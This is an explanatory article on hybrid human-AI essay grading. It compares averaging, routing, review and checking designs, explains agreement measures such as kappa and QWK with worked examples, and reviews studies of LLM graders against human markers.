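# Hybrid human-AI grading: how AI and teachers share the marking, how accurate the results are, and whether teachers accept them

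## What hybrid grading is and how its accuracy is measured

Hybrid grading is the scoring of student work by an AI system and human markers together. The work is mostly writing, from one-sentence exam answers to full essays, and AI is usually brought in because there is so much of it to mark. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admissions test, and each wrote two essays. Zhang (2013) uses these figures in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* to show what human scoring costs Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company that runs the GRE. Humans stay involved because they catch things that software misses and because someone has to be accountable for the grade.

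Hybrid grading covers arrangements that differ in who sees whose score and whose score is recorded. The same essay can get several different grades under these arrangements, even if every marker, human or machine, behaves the same way in each.

### One essay under four designs

Suppose a sixteen-year-old writes an essay, scored from 1 to 6, on whether cities should close their centres to cars. A trained marker who had not seen any other score would give it a 4, and the AI system gives it a 5.

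Under averaging, the marker and the AI score the essay separately, and neither has access to the other's score. A computer then combines the two into a hybrid score, here 4.5, which is final. Programmes that use averaging limit how far the two scores can differ. If the AI had given a 6, the two-point difference would have sent the essay to another human reader. The two scores can also be weighted unequally. Zhang mentions splits of one third to two thirds in either direction, and describes ETS combining human and machine scores in this general way for the TOEFL iBT, its test of English for foreign applicants.

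In routing, the AI scores every essay and estimates how likely its score is to match a human marker's. If this confidence score clears a cut-off, the AI's score is final and nobody reads the essay. Otherwise, a marker scores the essay without seeing the AI's score, and the marker's score replaces it. Texas scores its state reading and writing tests roughly this way, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, raises a concern about fairness, because two students in the same exam have their work marked in different ways and, unless the question has a plainly right answer, by slightly different criteria.

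Review is the design most teachers will meet in a classroom tool. The AI drafts a score, often with a comment, and the teacher sees the draft when opening the essay. The teacher can accept it, edit it or reject it; replacing the score is called an override. Because the teacher's decision is final, this design gives humans the most control in theory, but it is also the only one of the four in which the teacher sees the AI's score before deciding on one. Williamson notes that human review of every answer doesn't make an exam board more efficient, since somebody still reads everything, and lists uncritical review among the risks. It takes a trial to find out whether teachers work faster when they edit a draft than when they start from nothing.

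In checking, a person scores the essay first, and the AI's score is used only to decide whether a second person should read it. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, describe how the GRE did this. If the AI's score is close enough to the human score, the human score stands. If it is not, a second person reads the essay and the final score is the average of the two human scores, with a further human reading if those two differ by more than a point.

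So the same essay gets 4.5 under averaging, 5 or 4 under routing depending on the AI's confidence, 4 under checking, and under review whatever score the teacher decides on after seeing the AI's 5. An exam board can also let the AI mark everything and have people inspect a sample. Or it can give the AI some criteria, such as spelling and grammar, and a person the rest, but it must then avoid crediting the same quality twice. Comparative judgement, in which judges decide which of two scripts is better instead of scoring each one, also has hybrid forms.

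### From punched cards to language models

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, started Project Essay Grade in December 1964. Viadero (1995), in *Making the Grade*, traces the idea to Page's earlier job as a high-school English teacher, when Page, unlike the maths teachers, had a box of essays to mark at weekends.

In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page measured writing quality indirectly. Page distinguished "trins" (for intrinsic), the qualities human readers care about, such as an apt choice of words, from "proxes" (for approximations), the features a computer of the time could count, such as the proportion of uncommon words. At least four teachers judged each of 272 school essays, clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured thirty proxes in each one. Average word length correlated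 with the teachers' judgement at 0.51, and heavy use of common words at −0.48. A regression then found the weights that best predicted the teachers' scores, and the weighted proxes together correlated with those scores at 0.71.

In Page's most striking test, a computer used weights derived from one set of 138 essays to score a second set of 138, which four teachers also scored. Correlations between pairs of the five judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's correlations did not distinguish it from the teachers. That was an achievement, though a correlation of about 0.5 between two English teachers is a low standard to match. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order.

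The Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), which business schools use, was the first large-scale test to include automated essay scoring, according to *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005), a study for the council that owns the test. Until February 1999, two people read every essay. After that, one person and an ETS program called e-rater scored each essay, and a third reader stepped in when the two scores differed by more than a point. In the Daily Pennsylvanian's *E-rater essay scorer gets test run with GMAT* (1999), the council's head of assessment said that 97% of essays needed no third reader, and Jill Burstein, one of e-rater's developers, said that the rate had been about the same with two human readers. Burstein also said that e-rater might well not notice if a student had put good paragraphs in the wrong order.

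Weak spots like that are the best argument for pairing human and machine markers. Zhang recounts an experiment in which an early version of e-rater gave the top score to a very long essay that repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times, while human readers gave it the lowest (ETS later fixed this). Rudner and colleagues planted 78 fake essays among real ones to test IntelliMetric, the program that replaced e-rater on the GMAT in 2006. It caught every essay made up of copied text but had trouble with essays on the wrong topic, which it had not been set up to catch. The researchers did not consider this serious, because a human reader would see each essay anyway. That reasoning holds for averaging and checking but not for routing, where nobody reads most of the essays.

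These older engines learned from human marks, usually for one question at a time. IntelliMetric's makers got about 270 marked essays for each GMAT question. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can score answers without that training. As Williamson explains, a developer can give the model a mark scheme and a student's answer, perhaps with a few marked examples, and request a score. This matters for schools because a teacher who sets a new question does not have 270 marked answers to it. However, an LLM may give the same answer different scores, whereas an older engine gives it the same score every time. Even an LLM's designers cannot readily explain why it gave a particular score.

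### What the score is for

How much any of this matters depends on how the score is used. Formative assessment is meant to help a student improve, and a wrong score on a practice essay does little harm if it is corrected on the next draft. Summative assessment produces a grade of record, which may decide a university place. In 2013 ETS was already using e-rater as the only marker in its TOEFL practice service, but Zhang judged that the technology was not mature enough to be the sole marker for high-stakes decisions. Williamson took a similar position in 2026, arguing that an exam board needs more evidence as the stakes rise and as the machine's score carries more weight.

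The exam board Gateway Qualifications explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that in England an AI system cannot be the only marker, even when a school or college does the marking itself, because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Ofqual (2024) set out its wider policy on AI and updated it in July 2026 without changing the regulatory approach.

### Measuring agreement

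Nearly every study of AI grading measures how often the AI's scores match a benchmark, a set of scores that the researchers treat as correct. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays to which both markers give the same score. Many older studies also report adjacent agreement, which counts scores within one point of each other as a match and can make even random scoring look accurate. Rudner and colleagues showed this by including a dummy marker that drew its scores at random from the usual distribution of GMAT scores. Its scores were within a point of the human score on 71% to 74% of essays, because 87% of candidates get a 3, 4 or 5, but matched exactly on only 27% to 29%. Pairs of human readers agreed within a point on 94% to 98% of essays and exactly on 54% to 62%.

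Exact agreement has the same problem in a milder form, and the standard remedy is Cohen's kappa. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, give the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two markers would agree if each gave scores in their usual proportions without reading the essays. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

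In a hypothetical set of 100 essays, the benchmark scores are 20 threes, 60 fours and 20 fives. A tired marker gives almost every essay a four.

| | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Benchmark 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker gives 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Marker gives 4 | 19 | 56 | 19 | 94 |
| Marker gives 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

The marker and the benchmark agree on 1 + 56 + 1 = 58 essays (the diagonal), or 58%, which is within the range for pairs of GMAT readers. Chance agreement is the product of the two markers' shares for each score, summed over the scores. The marker gives a 3 to 3% of essays and the benchmark to 20%, so they would agree on a 3 by chance in 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006 of cases. The figure is 0.94 × 0.60 = 0.564 for a 4 and 0.006 again for a 5, for a total of 0.576. Kappa is therefore (0.58 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.004 / 0.424, or about 0.01.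 A kappa this low means the marker's scores give almost no information about which essays are better.

Suppose a more attentive marker also matches the benchmark on 58 essays but gives 20 threes, 60 fours and 20 fives. Chance agreement drops to 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.44, and kappa rises to 0.14 / 0.56 = 0.25. This agreement is still modest, but it is better than chance because the marker is responding to differences between the essays.

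Plain kappa counts a one-point miss and a three-point miss equally. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the most common measure in research on automated scoring, weights each miss by the square of its distance, so a one-point miss counts as 1, a two-point miss as 4 and a three-point miss as 9. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the weighted total to the total expected by chance. The tired marker's 42 misses are all by one point, so the total is 42. The total expected by chance is 46, which gives a QWK of 1 − 42/46, or 0.09. If the attentive marker's 42 misses are also all by one point, the total expected by chance is 80 and QWK is 0.48.

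The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures whether a marker is harsh or generous, which neither kind of kappa shows directly. It is the gap between two markers' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the scores. Both markers above average exactly 4, as the benchmark does, so both have an SMD of 0, and the SMD alone would not have identified the tired one. Conversely, an AI that adds one point to every benchmark score ranks the essays perfectly and has a correlation of 1 with the benchmark, yet its exact agreement is zero and its SMD is about 1.6. Yannakoudakis and Cummins object to correlation for this reason, but many studies still report it as if it showed accuracy.

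They also criticize kappa. In one of their pass-or-fail examples, the benchmark passes 80 essays out of 100. A system that passes 75 and agrees with the benchmark on 65 gets a kappa of 0, while one that passes only 20 and agrees on just 40 gets 0.12. So kappa can be higher for a system that is wrong more often, and kappas from different sets of essays are hard to compare. They discuss an alternative, the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible scores. But with three possible scores, it gives the tired marker and the attentive marker the same 0.37, which seems worse. QWK also tends to rise as the scale gets longer. Reading exact agreement, QWK and SMD together is safer than relying on any one of them.

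Test companies use rules of thumb. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the common ones: a QWK of at least 0.70 between machine and human, a machine-human QWK less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans, and an SMD below 0.15. The 0.70 threshold is based on the idea that, at that level, the machine should account for about half of the variation in scores. It is a convention, and ETS's own guidance, as Williamson summarises it, is that no single threshold suits every test.

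### The benchmark is somebody's opinion

These studies treat human scores as correct, but human markers make mistakes. Powers (2000), in *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment*, includes readers among the possible sources of error in an essay score. According to Zhang, some markers are always harsh, some let one good feature influence how they judge the whole essay, some gradually shift their standards over a long session, and some avoid the ends of the scale.

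This is why the usual benchmark is how often two humans agree. If two trained teachers give the same score to 58% of essays, an AI that matches one of them on 58% has done about as well as a colleague would. To match that teacher on 90%, the AI would have to predict the teacher's personal quirks.

Casabianca and colleagues analysed an item that asked students to describe a picture. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.823. The researchers define an answer's "true score" as the average it would get from a great many raters. An engine that predicted this true score perfectly would still correlate with a single rater at only about 0.91, the square root of 0.823. They estimated the actual engine's correlation with the true score at 0.993, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 with a single rater. The engine therefore agreed with a human rater more closely than another human did. Such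 results are common, but they don't prove that the machine judges better than people. The engine predicts the raters' average opinion with little added noise, so it also reproduces any bias they share.

Equal agreement rates can also hide different kinds of error. Williamson relays a warning from ETS's guidance that disagreement between two people mostly reflects individual quirks, while part of the disagreement between a machine and a person may be systematic. A machine that marks spelling slightly too harshly will do so for every weak speller, and averaging over thousands of essays will not remove the error. Good studies therefore repeat the measures for separate groups of students.

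### What happens when a person sees the machine's score

The measures so far assume that the markers work independently, but in the review design they don't. Psychologists have named the problems this can cause.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. For example, the teacher with the essay about cars sees the 5, skims the first paragraph and clicks accept.

Algorithm aversion is the reverse, rejecting a machine's output because it comes from a machine, even when it is as good as a person's. A teacher with this attitude might override the 5 without a reason they could give a student, or refuse to use the tool at all.

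Anchoring is being pulled towards a number one has already seen. Unlike automation bias, it affects careful people too. A teacher who reads every line and would have given an essay a 4 may find enough merit in it to give a 5 if the AI has suggested one. Williamson says one advantage of having the teacher and the AI mark in parallel is that it avoids anchoring, since the teacher never sees the AI's score.

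These effects make acceptance rates hard to interpret. If teachers keep 95% of an AI's draft scores, the AI may be very good, or the teachers may not be checking them. To tell which, researchers need either independent human scores for the same essays or some draft scores they know to be wrong.

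## What averaging, routing and review can do to scoring errors

Whether any of these designs gives better scores than a teacher or an AI alone depends mostly on how often the two make the same mistake and how well anyone can tell a good AI score from a bad one. Simple algebra makes this precise if we define an essay's true score as its average over a great many raters, and an error as the distance from that score.

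### Averaging

Suppose that the human marker's errors average out to zero and have a spread of sh points, and that the AI's do the same with a spread of sa. The correlation between the two sets of errors is r. It is 0 if the human's error on an essay gives no clue to the AI's, and close to 1 if both tend to overrate and underrate the same essays. The error variance of the average of the two scores is then:

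variance = (sh² + sa² + 2r·sh·sa) / 4

The spread is the square root of this. Suppose a human has a spread of 1.0 and an AI has a spread of 0.8. If r is 0.3, the variance of their average score is (1 + 0.64 + 0.48) / 4 = 0.53 and the spread is 0.73, which is smaller than either marker's. If r is 0.7, the spread is 0.83, which is smaller than the human's but larger than the AI's, so the exam board would do better to use the AI's score alone. The average and the AI's score have the same spread when r is 0.575.

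The break-even correlation also falls as the AI improves relative to the human. Once the spread of the AI's errors is below about 0.58 times the human's, a plain average is worse than the AI alone, even if the two markers' errors are uncorrelated.

People and AI often make different mistakes, so combining their judgements can improve accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition programs label 4,800 photographs, many of them blurred by added noise. After controlling for the right answer, the correlation between a person's judgement and a program's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. This is why a person paired with a program often beat two people, although pairs that included one of the weaker programs did not always do so. The Max Planck Society's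 *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models beat groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and AI made different mistakes. Neither study involved essays, so 0.4 is only a rough guide to what an exam board should expect.

In line with the algebra, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that one human rater plus two AI raters scored writing tests more reliably than three AI raters, but less reliably than one human plus one AI. The second AI rater lowered reliability because the score was a plain average of all three, which cut the human's weight from a half to a third.

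An equal split is the best one only if the two markers have the same spread. In general, the weight on the human score that makes the variance as small as possible is:

human weight = (sa² − r·sh·sa) / (sh² + sa² − 2r·sh·sa)

The AI gets the remaining weight. With r at 0.3, the human's weight is 0.34 and the AI's is 0.66, and the spread falls from 0.73 to 0.71. With r at 0.7, the human's weight is 0.15 and the spread is 0.79, slightly better than the AI alone. The human's weight reaches zero at r = 0.8 and is negative beyond that, which would be hard for an exam board to explain to parents.

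These gains are small, and economic forecasters, who have combined predictions this way since 1969, have found them hard to achieve. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review five decades of this work in *Forecast combinations* and report that simple averages are very hard to beat. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives one reason, which is that people have to estimate the weights from past errors, and mistakes in the weights add more error. In the example with r at 0.3, weights estimated from 18 essays would on average do no better than an equal split. A testing company with thousands of marked essays could estimate the weights well, but doing so would reduce the spread by only 0.02 points.

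All of this leaves out errors that always go in the same direction. If the AI gives every essay half a point too much, the average is a quarter of a point too high. The "optimal" weights increase that error to a third of a point, because they give the AI's score two thirds of the weight.

A board that knows how lenient its AI is can subtract the excess before averaging, but this works only if the excess is constant. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found that it varied with essay length. Across 18 large language models, the typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points above the human raters and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. Averaging the AI and human scores would halve these gaps to 0.26 and 0.39. Subtracting 0.52 from every AI score would close the gap for the shortest essays but leave the longest ones 1.3 points too low. The human raters may account for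 some of the gap, because their scores were more strongly correlated with length (0.73, against 0.42 for the typical model), and a long essay is not always a good one.

### Routing

For routing it is easier to count wrong scores than to measure spreads. If the AI's score stands for a share c of the answers, the total is:

error rate = c × (AI's error rate on those answers) + (1 − c) × (people's error rate on the rest)

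Suppose the AI marks 20% of all answers wrongly, but 5% of the 60% it scores with high confidence. It must then mark 42.5% of the rest wrongly. If people mark the rest instead and get 15% of them wrong, the overall error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%, and people read only 40 of every 100 answers.

This result depends on the AI being more confident when its scores are correct. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the AI would err on 20% of the answers it kept, and the total error rate would be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 15% = 18%, which is only slightly better than the AI alone (20%) and worse than human graders alone (15%).

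Even when the AI's confidence tracks correctness, routing may not be more accurate than full human marking, because answers that are easy for the AI are probably easy for people too. If people would also err on only 5% of the high-confidence answers, marking everything by hand would give the same 9% error rate, and routing would save labour without improving the scores. For accuracy alone, the best cut-off is the confidence level below which the AI is more likely than a person to be wrong. A board that also considers the cost of markers will let the AI mark more answers.

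Some evidence suggests that the confidence of essay-scoring systems can be trustworthy. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found that models for scoring French certification essays were well calibrated, meaning that scores given 80% confidence, for example, were right about 80% of the time. But a system can be well calibrated on average and still overconfident about a rare kind of essay, such as the off-topic fakes that IntelliMetric had trouble with. Tests on work that teachers have already marked show how much routing helps in practice.

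Routing also spreads the effects of leniency less evenly than averaging. If the AI scores half a point too high, routing gives the full extra half point to the 60% of students whose answers the AI keeps and nothing extra to the other 40%, while averaging gives everyone an extra quarter of a point. The half-point gap between students under routing quantifies Williamson's concern about fairness.

### Review

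Under review, the AI's wrong scores survive unless the reviewer catches them, and the reviewer may also spoil some scores that were right:

error rate = (AI's error rate) × (share of errors missed) + (share of AI scores that are right) × (share of those wrongly changed)

If the AI scores 20% of answers wrongly, and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors but wrongly changes 5% of the right scores, the final error rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. If the reviewer corrects only 30% of the errors, the final error rate is 18%.

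With these numbers, the reviewer has to catch more than 20% of the AI's errors to improve on its scores. If the reviewer would err on 15% of answers when marking from scratch, they have to catch more than 45% of the AI's errors for review to be more accurate than marking without the AI. Anchoring and automation bias both lower the catch rate, and experiments described later measure this effect by giving teachers deliberately wrong AI scores.

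Human review is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the AI errs on only 5% of answers and the reviewer behaves as before, catching 60% of the errors and wrongly changing 5% of the correct scores. Review then raises the error rate from 5% to 6.75%. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 95% of the errors or be much more reluctant to change scores.

In the checking design, which the GRE used, the first person never sees the AI's score. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyse a version for yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI decide separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose people mark a pass-or-fail answer correctly 85% of the time, the AI does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The final score is right when the first person and the AI are both right (68%), when only the AI is wrong (14.5%),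 and when only the first person is wrong (10.2%). That adds up to about 93%, or 7 wrong scores in 100, and the second person reads 29 answers in 100.

The table puts these results next to the amount of human reading, assuming that people err on 15% of whatever they mark.

| Arrangement | Wrong scores per 100 answers | Human readings per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 0 |
| One person alone | 15 | 100 |
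| Routing, confidence tracks correctness | 9 | 40 |
| Routing, confidence is noise | 18 | 40 |
| Review, 60% of errors caught | 12 | 100 |
| Review, 30% of errors caught | 18 | 100 |
| Checking, unrelated errors | 7 | 129 |

A review may be quicker than a full reading, so it could take less labour than it appears to here. The checking figure is a best case because people and machines make some of the same errors.

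### Does a person with an AI beat either one alone?

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the best single test of whether an expert who can see an AI's answer does better than the expert or the AI alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, they recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI program's estimate of the probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program did not use. They judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

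The program matched the benchmark better than 78% of the radiologists did. A perfect combination of its estimates and the radiologists' own would have done better than 86% of them. Radiologists who saw the program's estimates moved their own noticeably towards them, but they were no more accurate on average than those who did not see them, and they were about 4% slower. The clinical history did help, reducing the distance from the benchmark by 4%.

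The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the program's estimate helped when the program gave a condition a very low probability, and it hurt when the estimate was in the middle. From the pattern of answers, Agarwal and colleagues infer that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This second mistake amounts to leaving the r out of the averaging formula. A radiologist who sees a shadow, and then sees that the program has flagged it, counts it twice.

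The researchers then worked out how to route each case between the AI and radiologists, given the AI's estimate and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If a missed diagnosis is very costly, radiologists should handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, they should see the AI's estimate in every case they handle.

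I think we can expect something similar in marking, because a teacher and an AI also read the same essay. A teacher who notices weak paragraphing and then reads the AI's criticism of it can easily count it twice. The result may not carry over, though, because the program in the experiment, a 2019 image classifier, gave only probabilities, whereas an LLM can explain its score. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for generative AI. The radiologists also differed a lot, and 48% of them did improve with the AI's help.

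*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. In over 95% of the results, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the finding applies to review but hardly to averaging.

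When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One experiment included both cases. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the review formula, such people would have a higher catch rate and spoil fewer right scores.

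Combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. It seemed to improve performance on tasks where they produced something, although that gain could have been chance. Scoring is the first kind of task and writing comments is the second, so a teacher might benefit more from an AI's draft comment than from its draft score.

Where the rules forbid an AI from being the sole marker, as they do in England, the relevant comparison for review is a teacher working alone, not the better of the teacher and the AI. People with AI did beat people alone, which is a good argument for using AI in those schools. But this isn't a reason to show teachers the AI's score, since averaging, checking and routing also keep people involved.

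In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten sets of yes-or-no judgements, on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrests, and compared people who saw the AI's advice with the tie-breaking procedure. Tie-breaking was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while an independent second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. Tie-breaking was more accurate overall because the AI was right more often than not. It was less accurate than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on a task where people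 were barely better than chance, which is a reason not to use tie-breakers who can't do the task themselves.

Two later papers revisit the 2024 result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, which most of the earlier studies didn't use. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results bear on the second comparison, and the researchers' checks of the agents' work were small. Results tended to be better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, which fits the radiology finding, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

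The other paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), is a critical reply that re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. It found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. Without that feedback, people had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. Results were somewhat better in the studies with feedback, and best where the AI also gave explanations, while explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses. The evidence is tentative because no experiment varied the feedback itself. If the finding holds, review could work better than the averages suggest for markers who regularly find out which AI scores were wrong, but teachers marking a class set usually don't.

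## Tests on work that teachers had already marked

The formulas for averaging, routing and review all need an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. The easiest way to get one is to run a model on work that already has human scores and compare the scores. Nobody has to mark anything new, so researchers can test several models on the same scripts. AI companies have already replaced most of the models below, so patterns that recur across models are more useful than any single figure.

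### School tests

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 822 answers from Massachusetts state tests that trained raters had already scored. The pupils ranged from grade 3 to high school. For each answer, the model received the question, the official rubric (the criteria for each score) and sample answers at different score levels. The table gives the QWK between each model and the human raters, with the number of answers the model scored in brackets.

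| Model | Maths | Science | English: reading and analysis | English: written expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.951 (273) | 0.831 (158) | 0.785 (128) | 0.495 (128) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.874 (310) | not calculated (173) | 0.564 (110) | 0.393 (110) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.808 (297) | 0.818 (252) | 0.890 (113) | 0.755 (113) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.832 (294) | 0.831 (255) | 0.841 (125) | 0.778 (125) |

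In maths, GPT-5 gave 83.9% of answers exactly the same score as the rater, and its QWK is about as high as the correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 that Massachusetts reports between its own raters. In science, each of the four models matched the rater exactly on 54% to 58% of answers. In English, the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5, easily the best in maths, did badly on written expression, where Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, did best.

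These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. Some answers never got a score because the model timed out or returned output the software could not read, and GPT-5 scored only 158 of the 262 science answers. Tian and colleagues point out that long or messy answers are the most likely to fail, so the figures may leave out the hard ones. The set also contains about five answers per maths question, mostly marked on a scale from 0 to 4, which suggests roughly one answer for each score. In a real class, where most pupils might get a 2 or a 3, the same errors would give a lower QWK.

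### University maths, commands and diagrams

Agreement was much weaker on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam covering proofs, sets and algorithms. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six commercial LLM configurations on 28 scripts with seven open questions each. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking came closest on individual questions, differing from the human mark by 1.87 points on average and matching it exactly 22% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended came closest on the exam total, but it was still 8 points away on average, and the human totals spanned only about 30 points.

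A proof can be partly right in many more ways than a school maths answer, and the human marks on some questions ranged over ten points, which makes an exact match harder. Each exam answer had only one human mark, so nobody knows how far apart two lecturers' marks would have been.

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) compares how closely AI models agree with instructors and how closely instructors agree with each other. Three instructors independently marked 1,200 exam answers in which students wrote short commands for the Linux operating system. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between answers rather than between markers. It was 0.949 among the instructors and 0.888 between the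 best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the instructors' combined score.

The comparison favored the models in two ways. A combined score contains less noise than one instructor's, so it is easier to match, and the version of the measure used for the models ignores whether a model is consistently harsh or lenient. Even so, the models matched the instructors less closely than the instructors matched each other. Gemini's average error was 0.10 points per question, compared with 0.028 between instructors, on questions worth 0.25 to 1.25 points. Agreement also dropped as the commands became more complicated.

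In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), three teaching assistants (TAs) shared the marking of 92 software design diagrams, each against 40 criteria. Six open models then marked the same diagrams from a text description. GLM 4.7 came closest, agreeing with the TA on 88.56% of the criteria, and its total scores differed from the TA's by an average of 3.22 points out of 40. The models did best at judging whether a required element was present (97.5%). They did worst on elements described late in the exam question, where agreement fell to between 55% and 60% on some criteria. The researchers call these results close to a TA's performance, but only one TA marked each diagram, so the data don't show how often TAs agree with each other.

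These differences probably arise because models mark well when the criteria are explicit enough to check one by one. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, which compared GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini Pro 3 with human markers on physics exam questions, essays and plots. This explanation also fits the Massachusetts results, since maths has an answer key and written expression does not.

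### University essays

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* tested two versions of ChatGPT on 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, using seven marking criteria and four kinds of prompt. It is the study behind the August 2026 headlines about AI marking essays higher than people do. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, the average AI mark was higher in all but one case, and the AI and human marks for one essay differed by 40 points out of 100. But ChatGPT gave weak essays higher marks than people did and strong essays lower marks, and it agreed best with people in the middle of the range. Cardiff University (2026), where some of the researchers work, concluded that generative AI cannot replace human markers in higher education, which is a broad conclusion to draw from 50 essays in one subject and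 two versions of one product.

A larger study found that newer models also gave marks closer to the middle than human examiners did. *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, compared AI and human marks on undergraduate psychology essays. ThePrint, an Indian news site, gives the sample as 761 essays from three British universities and lists Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the models. The AI systems chose the same broad class (a first, an upper second and so on) as the human examiner between 35% and 65% of the time, according to ai@cam (2026). The University of Cambridge reports that, on average, every system gave several points less than the human examiner to essays the examiner had marked at 75, and several points more to those marked at 50.

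Some of this would also happen with a second human marker. An essay that gets 75 from one examiner has, on average, been a little lucky, and another examiner would tend to mark it slightly lower. To find out how much of the gap comes from the AI, researchers would have to compare it with the gap between two people who mark the same essays independently.

The AI systems gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, a pattern that luck does not explain. The researchers say that these features often have little to do with academic standards. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* found nearly the reverse, with human scores tracking length more closely than the typical model's did. So whether a model overrates long essays may depend on how much the human markers reward length. The Cambridge team sees more promise in the checking design, with AI as a "second pair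 of eyes" that could, for instance, pick out essays where its mark differs widely from the examiner's.

### Too strict or too generous

AI does not consistently mark more harshly or more leniently than people. ChatGPT was generous on the bioscience essays. Tian and colleagues noticed that their models also tended to inflate scores and rarely gave a zero, even though the instructions discouraged lenient marking.

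On the software diagrams, however, most of the models marked more harshly than the TAs. Qwen3-80B gave a lower mark than the TA 5.6 times as often as it gave a higher one, and its marks averaged about 3.5 points lower out of 40. GLM 4.7's marks averaged about 1.8 points lower. Gemma3-27b was close to neutral overall but too generous on some of the hardest criteria. The researchers suggest that the models applied the rubric more literally than the TAs did. All four models in the Linux study were also slightly harsh.

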